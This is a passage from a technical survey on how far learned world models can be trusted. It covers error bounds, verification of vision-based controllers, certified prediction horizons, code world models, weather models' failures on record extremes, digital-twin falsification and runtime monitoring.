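Nobody can improve the second bound without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. The machine is worth 100, but the model's estimate is 91. If the model instead misses a real risk of breakdown, the error is just as large and more dangerous. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees will have to come from changing what people train models to do.

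An agent that uses the model to choose its plan can lose twice as much, because the model might underrate the best plan by 9 and overrate another by 9. The agent could then choose a plan worth 18 less than the best one.

The premise that the one-step error is small in every state is hard to verify. Estimating the chance of a fifty-fifty event to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes about a million trials for a single action in a single state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that needs only the average error over the states the plan visits in the model. Its bound for the same example is about 20 instead of 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives another version, which uses the average error on recorded data and adds a term for how far the plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data, so the guarantee is weakest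 for plans least like that behaviour.

Total variation also ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the actual outcome. If a model predicts that a ball will stop at exactly 2.001 metres, but the ball always stops at exactly 2 metres, $d$ takes its largest possible value, 1, and the bound is useless.

### Estimating the error of an abstraction

If the model groups positions into 10-centimetre intervals, both predictions about the ball fall into the same group and the error disappears. Such a model is an abstraction, and its error is the difference between how its groups behave and how the real system behaves. Bisimulation merges only states that behave identically, but researchers have extended it to metrics that measure how much two states or models differ. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) reports that developers can now learn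 world models whose abstraction error they can measure.

Recorded moves are enough to estimate an upper limit on this error. Suppose a warehouse robot's model predicts which floor square the robot will reach next. For each move, we subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the square the robot actually reached. The average of these numbers estimates an upper limit on the average total variation error.

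For example, if the model gave the correct square an average probability of 0.98 over 10,000 independent moves, the estimate is 0.02. A standard inequality adds 0.012 for sampling error, so we can be 95% confident that the average error is below 0.032. If the squares also determine the rewards and the robot's choices, the error in the plan's average value is at most

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.032}{0.1^2} \approx 2.9$$

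on a scale of 10 with a discount of 0.9. With a discount of 0.99 the same calculation gives 317 on a scale of 100, which is no use to anyone. Long plans need far smaller one-step errors.

The estimate can also be much too high. If a robot slips left or right at random, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimated error is 0.5 even though the true error is zero. Delgrange describes current estimators as generally conservative and says they often assume that the data will keep coming from the same distribution. In one of Delgrange's examples, an agent trained in a warehouse's main corridor notices a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and none appeared in its training data. The average error measured in the corridor could be tiny even though the model is wrong about the shortcut.

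### Removing randomness from a camera model

Engineers can often write equations for how a vehicle moves but not for what its camera will see. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) models the camera with a network that generates its image from the physical state, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. The controller, another network, takes this image as input and outputs an action. The equations of motion then give the next state.

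The verifier follows a whole set of states through this loop. It calculates the set of images the model could generate from those states, then the set of possible actions in response, and then the set of next states. As in a sound abstraction, each set includes every possibility but may be larger than necessary. If the whole set of states is inside the goal after 20 steps, every run of the model from those starting states succeeds.

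Earlier image generators took random numbers as input along with the state, which helped them produce varied pictures. But a proof has to cover every value these numbers might take, and since they have no physical meaning, nobody knows what range to check. A wide range also makes the sets of images grow until the verifier can prove very little. In the pendulum example, one such generator allowed the rod to appear in places that should have been background.

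Geng and colleagues therefore removed the random inputs, so that each state has exactly one image. They also trained the model to generate images that lead the controller to the same action as the true image. University of Florida ECE's *New preprint*, a note from the research group, calls removing randomness "currently unfashionable". It reports that the images became slightly worse but the resulting behaviour matched the original system better.

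A proof about the model still had to be connected to the system with actual camera images. For this, Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a limit on the next one:

1. Pick a starting state at random, and run both the image-based system and the model from it for 20 steps.
2. Record the largest gap between the two runs.
3. Repeat this many times and sort the gaps. With 99 runs, take the 95th smallest.
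4. Widen the model's final set of states by that gap.

If the widened set is still inside the goal, the image-based system has at least a 95% chance of reaching the goal from a new random start. The method works even if no one knows why the model makes errors, but the new start must come from the same distribution as the test runs.

The table shows the gap for three standard control problems, and the share of successful groups of starting states that the verifier could certify.

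| | 95% gap | Certified without widening | Certified with widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

Small errors grow quickly in pole balancing, so most of the certificates for that problem disappeared. A generator with random inputs had a gap of 1.472 on the same problem, about 16 times as large.

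The 95% is an average over all starting states, and the failures could all lie in one small region. A certificate for one region would need test runs from that region. The "real" systems were simulations with computer-drawn images, so the result has not yet been shown to hold for a physical camera, where the difference from the model would be larger. A later version of the work, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, leaves out the conformal step. Its certificates apply only to the model, and it lists the transfer to the real system as future work.

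### Variation with a physical meaning

A model that generates only one image per state cannot show the same road at both noon and dusk. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that such a model gives a verifier no environmental variation to bound. Their model takes a few extra inputs for physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. The verifier can then cover every combination of conditions within those ranges.

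The two groups agree that random inputs with no physical meaning make proofs harder. Removing variation did little harm in the three control problems, where each state had one image, but it would matter much more outdoors.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their verifier on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. The verifier resolved a starting region if it either proved the region safe or found a crash in it, so the percentage resolved does not measure how often the car was safe. With grey images and an older image generator, it resolved every region, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% unresolved. With colour images and their new world model, it resolved more than 80%.

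They say the guarantee holds for the real car only as far as the model is faithful. Someone therefore has to compare the model's images with photographs taken under the stated conditions, and check whether the car will meet conditions outside the ranges the proof covers. For example, if the ranges cover only lighting, the proof does not apply when there is mud on the lens.

### A prediction horizon from the model's own dynamics

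Using the simulation lemma to limit how far ahead a plan is reliable requires measured errors. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) instead calculates a prediction horizon from the learned model itself. Suppose that, from any state, one step of the model multiplies a small error by at most a factor $\Lambda$ greater than 1. Replacing the Lyapunov exponent (the average rate at which small errors grow) with $\ln \Lambda$ in the formula for a chaotic system's prediction horizon then gives a guaranteed minimum. With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, this minimum is 48 full steps for $\Lambda = 1.1$, 25 for 1.2 and 6 for 2.

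Using the largest stretch found anywhere is often too pessimistic, because an error that grows at one step may shrink at the next. Wang's theorem therefore allows the scale on which the errors are measured to change from place to place and with direction. If the largest scale factor is $s$ times the smallest, the guaranteed horizon for an initial error $\varepsilon$ and a tolerance $\Delta$ is

$$T = \frac{\ln(\Delta/\varepsilon) - \ln s}{\ln \Lambda}.$$

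With $\Lambda = 1.2$ and $s = 2$, the 25 steps become 21. The changing scale is worth the loss of four steps if it makes $\Lambda$ small enough.

The theorem is about the model's dynamics and treats errors as small. It bounds how much the model magnifies an initial error, but not the new errors the model adds at each step because it differs from the world.

For some systems, no choice of scale gives a useful horizon. The method detects many of these by checking whether the directions in which errors grow and shrink stay clearly separate. If they don't, it gives no guarantee and uses a statistical estimate instead. The method worked well for learned models of the "cat map", a textbook chaotic system that stretches errors in the same way everywhere. The certified growth rates were 1.17 to 1.26 times the true one, so the horizons were a little too short, which is safer than too long. On the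 Hénon map, where the stretching varies, the certified rate was about three times too high and the method gave no guarantee. In 36 tests on four systems, no guaranteed horizon was longer than the true one.

### When a model's growth rate misleads

For larger public models, Wang could not obtain this guarantee and instead estimated a horizon from the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. The audit covered 84 trained models from TD-MPC2, a family of models for simulated robots. The method gave no horizon for 42 of them because the estimated growth rate was not clearly above zero. For 29 of these 42, the forecasts still soon went wrong because of errors that the growth rate does not capture.

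For the other 42 models, only 11 estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured horizon. Forecasts from 25 of these models typically reached the error tolerance within three steps, so one-step errors mattered more than error growth. The estimates were better for the 15 models whose forecasts lasted at least five steps, where eight were within a factor of 1.5.

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot world model from Meta, is a clearer example. Its error growth rate implied a horizon of about nine steps, but on 40 recorded episodes from a real robot, its error exceeded the tolerance from the first step. The tolerance was probably unsuitable, since the model's internal description of a scene normally changes by more than three times that amount in one step. The growth rate alone did not reveal this problem, so Wang pairs each estimate with a measurement of how quickly forecasts actually fail.

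Accurate one-step predictions do not guarantee a correct growth rate. Wang compared two networks trained on a simulated ring of 40 variables that all follow the same rule. Only one network had this symmetry built in. Both predicted the next step about equally well, but the network without it overestimated the growth rate by a factor of about 3.4.

Wang then used each network's horizon to decide when to take a limited number of new measurements, while the same network made the forecasts in both cases. With the symmetric network's schedule, forecasts were outside the tolerance about 10% of the time. The ordinary network's schedule used up the measurements too early, and forecasts were outside the tolerance 63% of the time. Measuring the ordinary network's true horizon first almost eliminated the difference.

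If the model and the world share a symmetry, it can also be proved that the model's error is exactly the same in every symmetrical version of a situation. For example, if pushing a box works the same way in every direction, in both the model and the world, then testing a push to the north also gives the error for a push to the east. That error can still be large. Someone also has to check that the symmetry is real, since on a sloping table a push would not work the same way in every direction.

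### World models written as code

A program that follows the right rules adds no error however many steps it runs. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs from rules in plain language. Their system accepts a program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking stated conditions, such as "stock is never negative". A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

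They tried this on three small worlds for which they had written correct programs by hand: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard, and a queue of hospital patients. The accepted programs matched the correct ones exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made a mistake in every run, the first after 2.3 steps on average.

The programs also gave exact answers to every question with values ten times outside the usual range. A small neural network trained on 10,000 examples got none of these right. A rule such as "subtract what was sold, but stop at zero" works for any number of items, but a network fitted to small numbers may have learned only an approximation that holds in that range.

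This comparison shows that when the rules are available, putting them in the model directly avoids errors that training would introduce. It does not show that code is a better way to learn from the same information, because the program's author received the rules, while the network had to infer them from examples alone.

A program "verified" in this sense can also be wrong. For example, a program that subtracts twice the number of items sold could pass a check that stock never falls below zero. Schwoebel and colleagues found that when a small language model wrote the programs, their checks accepted every one, although none followed all the rules exactly. Each check still improved accuracy over accepting programs unchecked. They warn that a world with subtly wrong rules would present its errors as fact to any system that learns from it.

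The method works only for worlds that someone can describe with named variables and explicit rules, such as an inventory, a schedule or a game. Worlds made of pixels are left to learned models. Even if a warehouse's stock-keeping code is perfect, someone still has to count the stock correctly and check whether the rules account for theft.

### Finding errors before acting

A learned model is easiest to improve where its predictions are wrong, but the agent has to decide what to try before it sees the result. Agents commonly choose by using the model's own uncertainty, or the disagreement between several models. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that these signals tend to be reliable where the model has plenty of data and already predicts well, and unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where a warning would be most useful. For a robot's world model, unfamiliar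 situations include the results of clumsy or random actions, which are rare in recorded data.

Their method splits the prediction into two easier questions, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{now}, \text{action}) \propto P(\text{next} \mid \text{now}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{now}, \text{next}).$$

The first factor is whether the next scene is plausible, which a network can learn from ordinary videos with no record of actions. The second is whether the action would explain the change. A network can often determine this from a small part of the scene, such as the robot's hand and the cup it is holding.

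One of the agent's networks then proposes several plausible future scenes, perhaps including one where the cup lies on its side. For each scene, a second network infers an action that would lead to it, and the world model predicts the result of that action. The agent carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed scene, and adds the actual outcome to the training data.

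Liu and colleagues prove that inferring actions can be much easier than predicting scenes, though only for simple linear models with random noise. Suppose 100 numbers describe a scene, four describe an action, and six of the scene's numbers are enough to infer the action. With 200 training examples, their formula gives the model that predicts scenes an average squared error more than 400 times that of the model that infers actions. This assumes that both problems have the same amount of noise and that an error in the action causes an equally large error in the scene.

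Real networks and scenes are not linear, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments. In nine simulated tasks, from grid worlds to robot manipulation, the method learned world models from about half as much data as other methods needed. It also improved the robots' performance by more than 22%.

The World Action Verifier checks whether three networks agree, which does not prove that their predictions are right. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the check does not show which one. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the world model and the network that infers actions learn from the same robot data and may share a mistake. Predictions are tested when the robot acts and a person or sensor records the result.

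### Learning and verifying together

Most of these methods check a model at one moment, and the result may no longer apply once the model learns something new or the agent changes its behaviour. Delgrange proposes "foundation world models", which an agent would keep and verify continuously while it learns. The proposal has four parts:

- Formal statements of the task, such as "deliver the package and never hit anyone", generate the rewards that the agent learns from.
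- A verifier checks the agent's behaviour against these statements during training, and can reject a change or direct the agent to collect more data.
- The agent keeps estimating the model's error in each region, and plans less far ahead where the error is large.
- In an unfamiliar place, a language model writes a new world model as a program, a verifier looks for faults in it, and the agent revises it after each round of experience.

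This would connect several separate methods. Local error estimates could provide the one-step errors that the simulation lemma needs. Programs would allow exact checks, as they do in small code worlds, and the agent would use failed verifications to decide what to explore. Like Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for guaranteed safe AI, the proposal bases its proofs on a world model, but here the agent itself builds and repairs the model.

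Safe policy improvement is an existing method that shows how learning and proof might work together. The agent keeps every model consistent with its data, and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. Suppose a delivery robot currently makes 20 deliveries an hour, and three models fit its data. They predict that a new route would give 26, 24 and 17 deliveries an hour. The robot keeps the old route until it has enough data to exclude the model that predicts 17.

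This approach needs a lot of data and has worked mainly in small worlds. Delgrange cites recent work that extends its theorems to deep networks, but says this work does not yet provide practical algorithms for acting with the world model. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges that programs written by a language model may be inconsistent. A verifier could find an inconsistency, but a consistent program may still describe the warehouse incorrectly.

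Continuous checking also needs evidence from places the agent has not yet been. A verifier could mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified and keep the robot out, but it could not certify the shortcut until someone counted the forklifts or sent the robot through under supervision.

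## Whether past accuracy justifies trust in new conditions

The warehouse robot's model had a good record in the main corridor, but that record was no evidence about the shortcut. Weather forecasting is useful for studying this problem because observations soon show whether a forecast was right, and new conditions occur regularly.

### How forecasters score a model

Forecasters usually compare a forecast with an analysis, which is a best estimate of the actual weather at every point on a grid. A forecasting centre makes one by combining observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has done this for decades of past weather, and most learned weather models train on the resulting dataset, ERA5. These models typically predict the weather 6 or 12 hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step.

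The most common score for a single forecast is the root mean square error. We square each error, average the squares and take the square root, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees give $\sqrt{18/3}$, or about 2.4 degrees.

Because small errors grow quickly in the atmosphere, centres also run an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that differ slightly. If 15 of the 50 predict record heat, the forecast probability $p$ is 30%. One score for such forecasts is the Brier score,

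$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better.

Learned models now do very well on such scores. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF's learned model became fully operational on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version followed that summer, and ECMWF reports that it scored up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble, though it did worse on some scores high in the atmosphere.

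Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) present WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model from Google DeepMind, in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. For each test year, they trained it only on data from earlier years. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble's average error reached 230 km in forecasts less than four days ahead.

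### Removing the strongest storms from training

Rare events contribute little to an average score, so a model can have an excellent record and still fail at them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a learned model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They removed from the training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They then asked the model to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

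For comparison, they trained versions on other data, with five copies of each version:

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though a little too weak |
| The same with a quarter removed at random, but all strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | Storms almost stop strengthening near the limit of the training data |
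| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean only | Many storms in that ocean reach Category 5, but less accurately than with all the data |

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the first two versions had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in this study. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted a pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone who relied on it would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast would have shown them that it was wrong.

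The usual scores did not show the problem either. The version trained without strong cyclones was as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest ones.

The model generalised from one ocean to another, which surprised the researchers because its inputs implicitly show where a storm is. However, it did not generalise between kinds of storm. The training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help, probably because temperature contrasts drive them, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones.

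Even the version trained on all the data did not reproduce an important balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre. Like the network that predicted orbits without learning gravity, it could forecast well without following the physical law. Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, but they expect the limitation to apply to other learned models because those models learn in much the same way.

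### A record storm in Dubai

In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km by 100 km square around Dubai. The previous maximum for that area in the training data was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast only about 25 five days ahead, but 44 one day ahead.

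GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or it might have learned from equally heavy storms of the same kind elsewhere. To find out, the researchers left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the model further on data altered so that no such storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The model's rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well.

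This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the model was trained on altered data in which storms of this kind never produce more than 30 millimetres. The cyclone experiment is more convincing on that point, since it removed the strong storms instead of making them look weak.

Training on a comparable storm somewhere does not always produce accurate forecasts either. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that produced about 90 to 100, even though its training data included one that produced 126. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to how rare such storms are and partly to these networks' tendency to blur fine detail, which flattens the peaks.

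### Record heat and the choice of score

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke a local record. The record was the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for that place and calendar month. For 2020, the paper found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. It counted each grid point and time separately, so one heatwave can account for many of these.

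Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all temperatures in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi usually had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking temperatures, HRES did better than all three at almost every forecast length. The learned models forecast too few records, and the further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it. The researchers say the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

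Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this compares two different kinds of forecast. These learned models are trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42 degrees and a 70% chance of reaching 37. The average is 38.5 degrees, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities will not forecast a record. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it gives one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 42 degrees.

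This helps explain why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why their errors on records were larger. On days that reach 42 degrees, the average is 3.5 degrees too low. A single run that gives 42 degrees 30% of the time and 37 otherwise has a larger root mean square error on those days, about 4.2 degrees. HRES therefore probably had some other advantage over the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

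Wessel and colleagues make a stronger case by comparing ensembles, which all give probabilities. They tested two newer learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a version of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since forecasters rarely publish raw output.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
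|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models gave the best probabilities. The correction closed the gap in the last column, so the raw ensemble missed many records largely because its forecasts were too cool or too close together, errors that forecasters know how to fix.

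The ranking also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models in the table clearly won when judged against the operational analysis, which they had extra training on. Against ERA5, they lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physics-based ensemble. They won again when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7% and 10% better three days ahead.

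Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records, but Wessel and colleagues found that this was wrong for heat in 2022. They studied only one variable in one year, however, and they do not rule out that learned models have difficulty extrapolating. The models may have learned about many of these record temperatures from hotter places, since a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid.

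Cyclone winds have been a harder test. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, gave better probabilities for the cyclone's position than the physics-based ensemble did. It still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

Part of this error arises because these models train on gridded data that is too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds. WeatherNext Cyclones also trains on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, and Alet and colleagues found that it forecast cyclone strength better than a specialised high-resolution physics model. Better data therefore corrected a fault that good average scores had hidden. This does not show that the model could forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

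### Digital twins and questions about actions

A digital twin is a simulation of a real process, such as a patient's body or an aircraft engine. A doctor might use one to predict what would happen if a patient received a different treatment. This is much harder to check than a forecast of what will actually happen, such as a weather forecast, because each patient's record shows only the result of the treatment they received.

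In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a digital twin correct if it gives the right probabilities of what would happen under every possible sequence of actions. They show that records of past cases cannot establish that a twin is correct without further assumptions about how people chose the actions. Oreskes and colleagues doubted that finite data could prove a model of nature true, but this limit applies even with unlimited records.

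Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded symptoms. Doctors give 70 of them a drug, and 63 of those recover. A twin predicts that 90% of such patients would recover with the drug, which matches the 63 out of 70. But the doctors may have withheld the drug from the other 30 because they looked frail, which nobody wrote down. If none of those 30 would have recovered with the drug, the true rate for all 100 patients is 63%. If all 30 would have recovered, it is 93%.

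The records can still refute a twin. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to calculate the limits:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.63, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.93.$$

A twin that predicts 50% is wrong whatever the doctors' reasons were, while one that predicts 80% may be right or wrong. More records of the same kind make the two limits more precise but don't narrow the gap between them, because that gap equals the share of patients who did not receive the drug.

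The limits soon become too wide to be useful when patients receive several treatments in a row, because few patients receive any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues found a way to calculate limits for narrower groups, such as patients whose blood pressure stayed low for two hours. Doctors often give patients in such a group the same treatment, and the limits move closer together as more of them receive it.

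They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Their data came from 11,677 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital who had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They used 5% of the patients to choose which predictions to test and the rest to test them. For the first four hours of treatment, they compared Pulse's average predictions for 14 quantities, such as heart rate and blood sodium, with the limits from the hospital's data. They ran 1,442 tests, corrected to keep the chance of even one false rejection below 5%.

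Pulse failed at least one test for most of the 14 quantities. It failed 24 of 94 tests for chloride in the blood, 21 of 94 for sodium and 10 of 86 for skin temperature. It consistently put chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. A developer can use these patterns to find the faulty part of the simulator, and a doctor can rely less on those outputs.

Comparing the twin directly with treated patients can be misleading. The test rejected one set of predictions that was close to the patients' actual values, but did not reject another that was further away. A small difference can refute the twin if nearly everyone in the group received the treatment, but even a large one may be inconclusive if few did.

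A randomised trial, for example, can do more than refute a model. Chance decides who receives the drug, so hidden frailty cannot affect the choice and the treated patients are a fair sample. But such trials are often slow, expensive or unethical. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same, as Cornish and colleagues point out. Their patients were in one hospital between 2001 and 2012, and Pulse might do better or worse elsewhere.

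According to *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), researchers also use the Pulse simulator to generate data for programs that learn to control ventilators. An error in such a simulator can therefore affect these programs even after training, when they no longer use it.

### Monitoring a model during use

A model's input can change after testing ends. AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis that ECMWF's physics-based system produces, and ECMWF upgraded that system in 2026. The upgrade changed the model's input, although the atmosphere behaved as before. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that forecasts became less accurate, especially in the Arctic, and that training on data from a prototype of the new system reduced this loss of accuracy.

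ECMWF could prepare for this because it had planned the upgrade, but other faults appear only in use. Slides from ECMWF (2026) report that early results were very good after AIFS went into operation, but that its rain forecasts later showed a fault that ECMWF nicknamed "Rain Pox".

A monitor checks for such problems by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a safe mode, where it might slow down, stop, hand control to a person or use a simpler controller. This check does not depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which may be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

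Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a delivery robot predicts its position one second ahead. On a dry floor, its error averages 0 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. On oil it slides, and the average error rises to 3 centimetres with the same standard deviation. The monitor checks once a second and stops the robot if it has overshot its predicted position by more than the threshold. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the results for an eight-hour day are as follows.

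| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of missing oil at one check | Average time on oil before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | about 650 a day | 16% | 1.2 seconds |
| 3 cm | about 39 a day | 50% | 2 seconds |
| 4 cm | about 1 a day | 84% | 6 seconds |
| 5 cm | about 1 in four months | 98% | 44 seconds |

No threshold is best for every purpose. If each false alarm wastes a minute, a 3-centimetre threshold wastes 39 minutes a day. That may be reasonable near a staircase but not in an empty warehouse. If there is oil on the floor once every ten days, about nine in ten alarms at a 4-centimetre threshold would be false, and staff might start to ignore them.

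A monitor can improve the trade-off by averaging the errors over blocks of four seconds. The random part of the errors then partly cancels, and the standard deviation falls to 0.5 centimetres. With a threshold of 2 centimetres, the monitor gives about one false alarm every four days, and a block spent entirely on oil triggers the alarm 98% of the time. However, averaging delays the alarm by several seconds.

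The monitor also has to measure something that would reveal the failure. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones had normal global scores, so a monitor that tracked only those scores would have raised no alarm. A forecaster who compared the storm's actual pressure with the forecast would probably have noticed the problem within a day or two, which might have left time to warn people if the storm was still far from land.

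A monitor detects a failure only after it has begun, so it is most useful when early errors are harmless and a safe fallback exists. Stopping is a safe fallback for a robot on a flat floor but not for an aircraft in flight. Forecasters can switch to a physics-based model, and Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to fund and run such models alongside learned ones. A second learned model would be a weaker backup, because Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models tended to make errors on the same records.

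### Evidence that developers should provide

Jie Zou, a safety researcher at the University of York, argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that accurate prediction alone does not justify trust. Zou gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that engineers have tested under certain assumptions about visibility and sensors. On the road, the vehicle must keep checking whether those assumptions still hold. It must also work out how a change affects safety, which requires knowing what poor visibility causes as well as what usually accompanies it.

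Zou therefore wants world models to represent their assumptions, uncertainties, causes and operating limits explicitly. Engineers should use the same assumptions when they design, simulate, test and monitor a system. Otherwise a simulation might count fog as rare while the monitor treats it as normal. Explicit, shared assumptions would make it easier to notice when one of them fails, but they would not reveal an assumption nobody had thought of, such as that the road is free of ice.

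Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* discusses a 2026 brief by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. Existing rules for AI mostly concern what a system generates or what it may do. The brief adds the question of whether a learned environment, the simulated world in which people train and test other systems, is accurate. It warns of "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong". An error in that environment can affect every robot trained in it and every safety certificate based on it.

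The Stanford Law School post draws up its own requirements from this idea. Whoever deploys a system should first show that the learned environment is valid for the intended use, so a simulator for a game needs less evidence than one for a surgical robot. The main requirements are:

- tests in the real world before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation;
- measurements of how well results transfer to real conditions, and of how safely the system behaves at the edge of what the environment covers;
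- safe behaviour in situations that the environment leaves out or gets wrong;
- a record, with times, of what the system perceived, what it inferred and what it did, including the versions of the model and simulator;
- protection against people who tamper with the training data, the sensors or the simulation.

The post does not set numerical standards, because the methods for evaluating world models are still developing. It also asks developers to say where a learned environment stops being reliable, which can take a lot of computation to find out. Sun and colleagues had to train 25 copies of one weather model, each for about a week on four graphics processors, to answer that question for one kind of storm.
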